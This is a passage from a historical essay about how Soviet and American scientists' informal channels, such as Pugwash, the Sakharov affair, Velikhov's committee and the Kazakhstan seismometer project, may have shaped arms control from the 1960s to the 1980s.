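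Limits on missile defence did not achieve all that opponents of such defences had promised. A chart in von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*, shows that the Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s. The limits removed one reason to build more missiles, but both sides had others.

### Did the talks change Soviet policy?

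The American physicist Frank von Hippel (1989), in *Arms Control Physics*, had no doubt that Artsimovich and Millionshchikov helped bring their government round to the American position and so contributed to the treaty. His only cited source for this is a footnote in a 1984 chapter by Raymond Garthoff, one of the State Department officials at the briefing of December 1967. Garthoff was well placed to know what the Americans had hoped for, but it was much harder to tell from Washington what Soviet leaders thought.

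Soviet scientists later gave a similar account. When President Reagan revived missile defence in 1983, a group of them wrote to their American colleagues to ask whether the Americans had changed their minds. According to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*, the group recalled in the letter that American physicists had played key roles in persuading senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s. This account is useful because it comes from the Soviet side, but the group wanted American help and so had good reason to be generous with credit.

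Evangelista makes the most careful case for the scientists' influence. Pugwash scientists could reach the few people who decided arms policy, including Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, and Alexei Kosygin, the premier. Mstislav Keldysh, the Academy's president, gave the SADS group lunch on the last day of the 1967 meeting, and he later argued for a policy of deterrence at an important meeting on Soviet missile forces. While the scientists were making their case, Soviet officials also began to say that missile defence could be destabilising. The officials may have believed this, or may have used American terms because they wanted a deal.

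The German political scientist Bernd Kubbig also thinks well of the talks. Kubbig (1996), a study of Pugwash, SADS and the treaty called *Communicators in the Cold War*, has "historical success and lessons for the future" in its title. Kubbig (1998) is more guarded, finding that the sources show both the importance of Pugwash as a place to communicate and its limits. The claim about communication is easier to prove, because the minutes of 1967 show each side learning what worried the other, whatever their governments did next.

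There are at least three other explanations for the Soviet decision. One is that the Moscow system was a failure. In May 1966 Spurgeon Keeny, on the White House national security staff, wrote that a very small number of missiles with decoys could probably overwhelm it. Its designers had prepared for only six or seven incoming missiles, according to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017). If Soviet advisers had already given up on defence, the leaders could get an agreement they wanted for other reasons while conceding very little. But at least one Soviet institute had not given up, and in the late 1960s it suggested shooting down warheads with lasers or particle beams, as von Hippel and colleagues recount.

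Cost is another possible explanation. Kohler told the American group in 1967 that Kosygin was conscious of the expense of the arms build-up, though Kohler was not sure that the military or Brezhnev was. But the Soviet Union kept spending heavily on offensive missiles, so an explanation based on cost would have to explain why the leaders economised on defence in particular.

The third explanation is American pressure. The United States was developing its own missile defence, along with multiple warheads that could get through the Soviet one, and Moscow may have wanted to stop a competition that it expected to lose. The effect of this pressure is hard to separate from that of the talks, because Ruina and Rathjens were among those who told the Soviet side what the Americans would do. This explanation is also hard to reconcile with the first, because leaders who thought that missile defence could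 never work had little reason to fear the American version, unless they suspected that American engineers could solve problems that their own had not.

The scientists' talks probably contributed to the treaty but may not have been necessary for it. American officials made the same argument once the negotiations began, and Soviet leaders could have learned it from them. The scientists had the advantage of starting several years earlier and of having a Soviet academician, rather than an American diplomat, explain the idea.

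Soviet papers could narrow this down. A memorandum from Millionshchikov, Artsimovich or Keldysh, written before November 1969 and warning that defence would provoke more missiles, would be strong evidence that the scientists had influence, especially if the leaders repeated its reasoning in internal documents. Pessimistic test reports, and generals who raised no objection to limits, would suggest that technical failure was the reason. Budget papers might show that cost came first, and a Soviet position that shifted with each American decision on missile defence would suggest that American pressure mattered. Evangelista has looked for such evidence. According to notes of a conversation in March 1994, published as Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (1994), he had worked in the Soviet archives and there was less there than one might hope.

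## Markov, Velikhov and the new channels of the 1980s

Moisey Markov took over the Soviet Pugwash Committee after Mikhail Millionshchikov's death in May 1973. In 1960 he had suggested placing detectors deep in a lake or the sea to search for neutrinos, which pass through almost all matter, and physicists later built such detectors in Lake Baikal and elsewhere. From 1967 he headed the Academy's nuclear physics division, a senior post but one with less influence than the vice-presidencies that Topchiev and Millionshchikov had held.

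Many Western participants came to feel that the Soviet side treated Markov's position as a sinecure, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Pugwash at Thirty* (1987). Veterans of the American bomb project founded the Federation, an arms control group, in 1945. Vladimir Pavlichenko, who had come to the first conference as translator and KGB man, was still secretary of the Soviet group.

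Pugwash itself held 18 workshops between December 1982 and June 1987, half of them on nuclear forces in Europe. Its secretary-general credited a study group on chemical weapons with arranging a visit to a large East German chemical plant, which helped open the way to official visits between East and West.

The Soviet side avoided putting its name to anything that contradicted Soviet policy. Its representatives had to approve Pugwash statements, so no statement could openly contradict that policy. Rotblat told Spencer that the KGB man who rebuked Vasily Emelyanov in 1973 also more or less forced him to withdraw his name from a statement he had already signed. At the 1987 conference in Gmunden, Austria, a participant asked whether the Soviet Union could accept disarmament on condition that the United States stayed within the ABM Treaty. The Soviet participants answered with a joke, and the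 idea never reached the written summary. Two weeks later a Soviet official told an American television network that the idea was roughly Moscow's strategy.

Markov resigned a few days before the Gmunden meeting, at 79. He cited his health and his disappointment with the results of his work. Ten years earlier he had urged Pugwash to circulate millions of copies of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, and later he had called for a world congress on its ideas, but neither had happened. He wanted Pugwash to have a higher profile and to push harder for general and complete disarmament.

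### The Sakharov case

Andrei Sakharov, who helped invent the Soviet hydrogen bomb, called in a 1968 essay for cooperation between East and West and for free debate at home. After the essay appeared abroad, the authorities barred him from weapons work. On 21 August 1973 he told foreign journalists in his Moscow flat that détente would be dangerous without democratisation, because it would strengthen a state that hid everything from the outside world.

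A week later Soviet newspapers began to print a letter from 40 members of the Academy, who censured Sakharov for statements against "the Soviet Union's policy of détente". They wrote that his activity discredited "the honour and dignity of a Soviet scientist". A Chronicle of Current Events' *About Sakharov, Dec ’73 (30.11)* (2016), an online translation from an underground human rights journal of the time, quotes parts of the letter and names nine of the signatories, including Markov, the former Academy president Alexander Nesmeyanov, and Yuli Khariton, who ran the secret laboratory where Sakharov had worked.

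According to sakharov.space, a website about Sakharov's life, the KGB initiated the public campaign, so the signatures are poor evidence of what each man believed. But it was possible to refuse, and Rotblat recalled that Peter Kapitza did. Markov, one of the main Soviet figures in Pugwash, signed three months after Millionshchikov's death, publicly condemning his colleague Sakharov for what he had told foreigners about détente. Sakharov replied on 8 September that the newspapers had presented him almost as an advocate of war.

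In October 1975, 72 members of the Academy signed a declaration against Sakharov's Nobel Peace Prize. *Sakharov’s Friends & Foes, Dec ’75 (38.1)* (A Chronicle of Current Events, 2016) records that Veniamin Levich, a corresponding member, asked in an open letter what could have made them sign it.

In January 1980, after Sakharov denounced the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the government exiled him to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners. He criticised the Academy's leaders, among others, in his *Open Letter to the President of the Academy of Sciences* (1980). The president, Anatoly Aleksandrov, had been a Soviet delegate at the Moscow Pugwash conference of 1960.

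Rotblat said that Pugwash had tried without success to bring Sakharov to its meetings before his exile to Gorky, and that it protested when he was exiled. After that it exchanged letters with him but "couldn't do anything at all". Rotblat did not say what form the protest took, and he mentioned no protest from the Soviet committee. A conference probably could not have condemned the exile in its own name, because a joint statement would have needed Soviet approval.

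The Federation of American Scientists had more freedom. When Moscow refused its director, Jeremy Stone, a visa to come and complain about Sakharov in 1980, the Federation stopped receiving Soviet embassy staff unless the ambassador asked. These protests delayed contact, but Stone got to Moscow in November 1983 for talks on missile defence, and interviewed Sakharov's wife while he was there. The Federation's *FAS Visit to Moscow initiates Star Wars Dialogue* (1983) carried both his account of the talks and the interview.

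Some Soviet scientists were friendlier to Sakharov in private. The best-documented example is Vitalii Goldanskii, the physical chemist who succeeded Markov in 1987. His 1990 memoir, *Scientist, Thinker, Humanist*, describes how Sakharov and his wife visited him in hospital a few months after the 1973 campaign. They discussed Alexander Solzhenitsyn's *Gulag Archipelago*, which had just appeared. In February 1974 Sakharov came into the crowded hospital lobby and loudly condemned Solzhenitsyn's expulsion from the country. Goldanskii agreed, but he was uncomfortable that others could hear and tried to change the subject.

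Goldanskii later worked for Sakharov's return. In Spencer's *Vitaly Goldansky (led Soviet Pugwash), 1992*, he says that from 1985 or even earlier he and Roald Sagdeev, director of the Academy's Space Research Institute, drafted a letter to Mikhail Gorbachev, who became party leader in March 1985. Evgeny Velikhov had asked for the letter and passed the drafts up through party officials, who sent them back for changes. It went through five or six versions. The two men had to argue that Sakharov's return would benefit the Soviet Union, without hinting that the leadership was giving in to foreign opinion.

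Another version credits Eric Fawcett, a Canadian physicist. In Russian Peace and Democracy's *Eric Fawcett*, he told Spencer that he had spoken up for Sakharov at a scientists' meeting in Moscow, and that Sakharov was present at the next one. Spencer later told Rotblat that this had prompted Goldanskii to act, but Goldanskii contradicted this in his interview with her. He remembered Fawcett's July 1986 appeal but said that it did not lead to the decision to bring Sakharov back, and that he had started on the letter months before.

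Sakharov returned to Moscow on 23 December 1986. Velikhov was planning an international forum on disarmament for February, and Sakharov's continued exile would have embarrassed the hosts. In *An appreciation*, von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025) hold that this put overwhelming pressure on the Politburo. In *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions*, von Hippel (2017) says only that the forum may have affected the timing. Goldanskii thought that Gorbachev already wanted to release Sakharov and needed arguments that his Politburo colleagues would accept. Nothing in his account suggests that Markov's committee was involved. Sakharov eventually came to Pugwash, and in 1989 at Cambridge, Massachusetts, he proposed putting nuclear reactors underground, which not everyone there supported.

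### Velikhov and the channels beside the committee

Velikhov could pass on such a letter because he had advised the party leadership for years. He was born in 1935 and trained at Moscow State University and the Kurchatov Institute. At 30 he was running a research site outside Moscow for generators that made electricity by sending a rocket's exhaust through a magnetic field. He later succeeded Lev Artsimovich as head of fusion research. The Academy elected him a full member in 1974 and made him a vice-president in 1978, the post Millionshchikov had once held.

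Velikhov also developed high-powered lasers, which interested the armed forces, and advised the Central Committee on high-technology weapons programmes. In Spencer's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*, he says that he worked on tactical laser weapons but not on space weapons. He also says that he was a member of the Central Committee but never believed in communism, and that he held no official post as Gorbachev's adviser. Most of what is known about his secret work comes from him and his friends, who admired him, so the details deserve some caution.

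One of Velikhov's tasks was to review a proposal by Vladimir Chelomey, a leading missile designer, for a shield of orbiting interceptors. Velikhov dated this to 1978 and 1979, and said that his group "found all the holes in it" and stopped the project. So he had already studied a Soviet plan for missile defence in space when the American one appeared.

By then the most useful talks with Americans were moving away from the Pugwash committee. In 1980 the US National Academy of Sciences set up a Committee on International Security and Arms Control. The American physicist Richard Garwin calls it a direct successor to the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025). Paul Doty helped found both groups. From June 1981 the new committee met a counterpart group from the Soviet Academy. Nikolai Inozemtsev, director of the Institute of World Economy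 and International Relations, first led the Soviet side and invited Velikhov to join, and Velikhov took over in 1982.

These talks soon led to a Soviet moratorium on testing anti-satellite weapons. Velikhov and Garwin discussed banning the weapons in early 1983, Velikhov took the idea to Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior general, and in August the party leader, Yuri Andropov, declared the moratorium. According to von Hippel, the treaty that Moscow then proposed at the United Nations drew substantially on a draft by Garwin and Kurt Gottfried of Cornell University. Velikhov was optimistic that summer, but after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, he thought the chance of an agreement with Andropov was gone.

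The Committee of Soviet Scientists began as a response to President Reagan's speech of 23 March 1983, in which he asked American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". On 18 April the Federation answered the Soviet scientists' letter, saying that it still opposed missile defence. On 19 May a national conference of scientists that Velikhov had organised set up the committee, which he chaired. His deputies were Sagdeev, the military historian Andrei Kokoshin, and the physicist and television presenter Sergei Kapitsa, son of Peter Kapitza.

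Velikhov gave two reasons for founding the committee. He told von Hippel that he wanted to teach a new generation of Soviet scientists, himself included, about arms control, and to reopen the discussion of missile defence with the roles reversed. He told Spencer that the Federation and a similar American group did not want to deal with the official Academy. The second reason is a little odd, since the committee was part of the Academy and its chairman was an Academy vice-president. But its name gave the Americans a less official-looking partner while many of them were boycotting Soviet institutions over Sakharov.

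After some internal debate, the members decided to produce studies as well as declarations. This distinguished them from much of the Soviet peace movement, and the Americans welcomed it. By 1987 all three Soviet members of the Pugwash governing council also belonged to the new committee. The Federation concluded that "Velikhov's men" now controlled the Soviet side of Pugwash as well.

### Answering Reagan's plan

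The Soviet leadership had to decide whether to copy Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars". One American concept was to put hundreds of lasers into orbit to burn holes in Soviet rockets as they rose. Garwin helped the Soviet scientists understand its weaknesses. The laser stations would be huge and vulnerable to attack, and decoys would be a problem, as they were for earlier defences. The Soviet Union could exploit both weaknesses without building a shield of its own.

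Velikhov first made this argument in secret. He said that Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister, asked him at the end of 1983 to chair a group on the American plans, and that its report described the shortcomings of lasers and particle beams. The report was still classified in 1997. In 1984 Sagdeev and Kokoshin led a study for the Committee of Soviet Scientists that recommended an "asymmetric response", meaning cheap countermeasures instead of a matching programme. The committee published its conclusions as a book in Russian and English in 1986. Its members worked from American magazines and rough calculations, but some Soviet readers wrote in to demand their prosecution for giving away military secrets.

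Gorbachev adopted the recommendation. He called missile defence "sheer fantasy" in an interview in September 1985, and later said that a system to defeat the American one would cost a tenth as much. Over the next two years the government phased out most of the Soviet missile defence programmes he had inherited, according to Physics Today. This is hard to reconcile with Velikhov's claim that the Soviet Union spent nothing on Star Wars. According to von Hippel, the studies had very little direct effect on the American debate. Gorbachev's decision, however, weakened the argument that the Soviets would build a space shield first if the Americans did not.

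The decision did not settle how to negotiate. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev refused to cut nuclear missiles unless Reagan kept his programme within the ABM Treaty for ten years. If countermeasures were so cheap, this condition made little sense. Velikhov told Spencer that the Central Committee and the defence and foreign ministries believed the Americans would succeed and pressed this view on Gorbachev. "I was not strong enough to counteract it," he said.

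At Velikhov's forum in February 1987, Sakharov publicly urged the Soviet Union to drop the condition, arguing that the American programme would collapse on its own. Some Soviet strategists at the meeting strongly criticised him. He had discussed the idea with Stone and von Hippel in his flat three days earlier. The KGB recorded the conversation and sent Gorbachev a partial transcript. On 25 February Gorbachev's close adviser Alexander Yakovlev sent him a memo recommending the same change. His argument rested mainly on Western public opinion. The Politburo agreed the next day to negotiate separately on medium-range missiles. In December Gorbachev and Reagan signed a treaty that eliminated more than 2,600 missiles.

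Gorbachev later wrote that the forum had made a great impression on him. His American friends believe that Velikhov and Sagdeev had already been making Sakharov's argument to him in private. But when Spencer asked Velikhov whether he had advised simply ignoring Star Wars, Velikhov said no. There is therefore better evidence that the scientists influenced the choice of countermeasures than that they influenced the change in negotiating position, for which Yakovlev and Sakharov both have a strong claim to credit.

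### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

On 6 August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, arguing in part that nobody could verify such a halt. Distant instruments were already quite good at detecting tests. A Norwegian seismic array had picked up a half-kiloton explosion at the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, during an earthquake elsewhere. Instruments inside the Soviet Union would be more convincing, but Moscow had resisted most kinds of inspection for decades.

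At least two people independently proposed non-governmental monitoring of nuclear tests. In October 1985, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov suggested a non-governmental laboratory to detect nuclear explosions. "We do not need anyone's permission to make it," he said. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, wanted private scientists to monitor both countries' main test sites. Von Hippel has wondered whether Kokoshin passed Cochran's idea on to Velikhov. This is unlikely, because Cochran presented it to the Soviet scientists in March 1986, five months after Velikhov spoke in Copenhagen.

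Cochran had already taken his plan to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, which found it unacceptable. Stone suggested that he try the Academy instead. In May 1986 Velikhov and von Hippel held a workshop in Moscow to compare the proposals. Two of them depended on the American government, which left only the NRDC's. Velikhov consulted colleagues and sought government approval over a weekend, then signed an agreement with the NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind. He urged the Americans to come back within about a month, and their seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan on 9 July.

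It is less clear who approved this. Velikhov said that he had discussed the idea with Gorbachev and Akhromeyev before Copenhagen, which suggests that his remark about permission was somewhat for effect. The Americans were already in the country when the Politburo considered the project. Some officials objected that the United States was offering nothing in return. Velikhov recalled that the defence ministry called it high treason to let foreigners so close to the test site. Afterwards he asked Gorbachev what to do, and Gorbachev told him to follow the discussion, which he took as freedom to continue. He told von Hippel a different version, in which Gorbachev wondered whether to go ahead and Velikhov replied, "Sorry boss, they are already here!" In both versions, Gorbachev let the project continue without formally overruling his colleagues.

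The first seismogram quickly had an effect in Washington. On 8 August Congressman Edward Markey showed it on the floor of the House of Representatives, which voted that month to stop American tests above one kiloton for a year if the Soviet Union did the same. The Senate took much longer to persuade. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, and Congress did not force an end to American tests until 1992. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty followed in 1996 but has never entered into force.

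As part of the project, Soviet seismologists also worked near the Nevada test site in 1988, after Velikhov had complained to Reagan in a letter. Using chemical explosions, the two teams found that seismic waves faded much faster in Nevada's soft ground than in the hard rock of Kazakhstan. A Soviet test would therefore look larger from a distance than an American test of the same size. Velikhov believed this explained American accusations that the Soviet Union had exceeded the agreed 150-kiloton limit.

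### Velikhov's access and Gorbachev's wishes

Goldanskii, who had reason to claim credit for Pugwash, told Spencer that Gorbachev's policies would have been the same without it. He thought Gorbachev had understood for himself that the Soviet bloc, with less than a quarter of the world's income, could not keep up the arms race. The Americans also knew that the reformers were using them. Von Hippel noticed that when he spoke in front of Gorbachev, Kokoshin made sure he recommended a less offensive arrangement of conventional forces. Von Hippel suspected that his title, chairman of the Federation of American Scientists, made him sound like the spokesman for all American scientists.

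This view explains the response to Star Wars fairly well. A leader who wanted to save money needed little persuading to choose the cheaper option, and Soviet reviewers had rejected a space shield before Gorbachev came to power. But the ministries were telling him that the Americans would succeed, and Velikhov and Sagdeev gave him technical grounds to disagree.

The argument is less convincing about the seismometers. Gorbachev wanted a test ban, but the Foreign Ministry had turned Cochran down, and the Politburo would probably have done the same if Velikhov had waited for its consent. Even Goldanskii cited this experiment as a case of direct influence by scientists. The 1983 moratorium on anti-satellite weapons also shows that Velikhov could get something done under an earlier leader, though Andropov's decision required little sacrifice and led to no treaty.

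Velikhov's close access to Gorbachev had its dangers. In 1987 a geochemist told Velikhov that instruments could detect nuclear warheads on ships from kilometres away. Velikhov passed the claim on to Gorbachev before anyone had checked it, and Gorbachev announced it publicly. The claim was wrong. When Soviet and American scientists tested detectors on a Soviet cruiser in 1989, the best of them worked at about 70 metres.

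Velikhov's influence also depended on how much power Gorbachev had. In the spring of 1989 Gorbachev asked him to chair the new parliament's committee on the armed forces. Velikhov accepted, although it would have meant giving up science. By the second week of the session his name was off the list, and Sagdeev learned from a friend in the leadership that the military industry wanted its own man.
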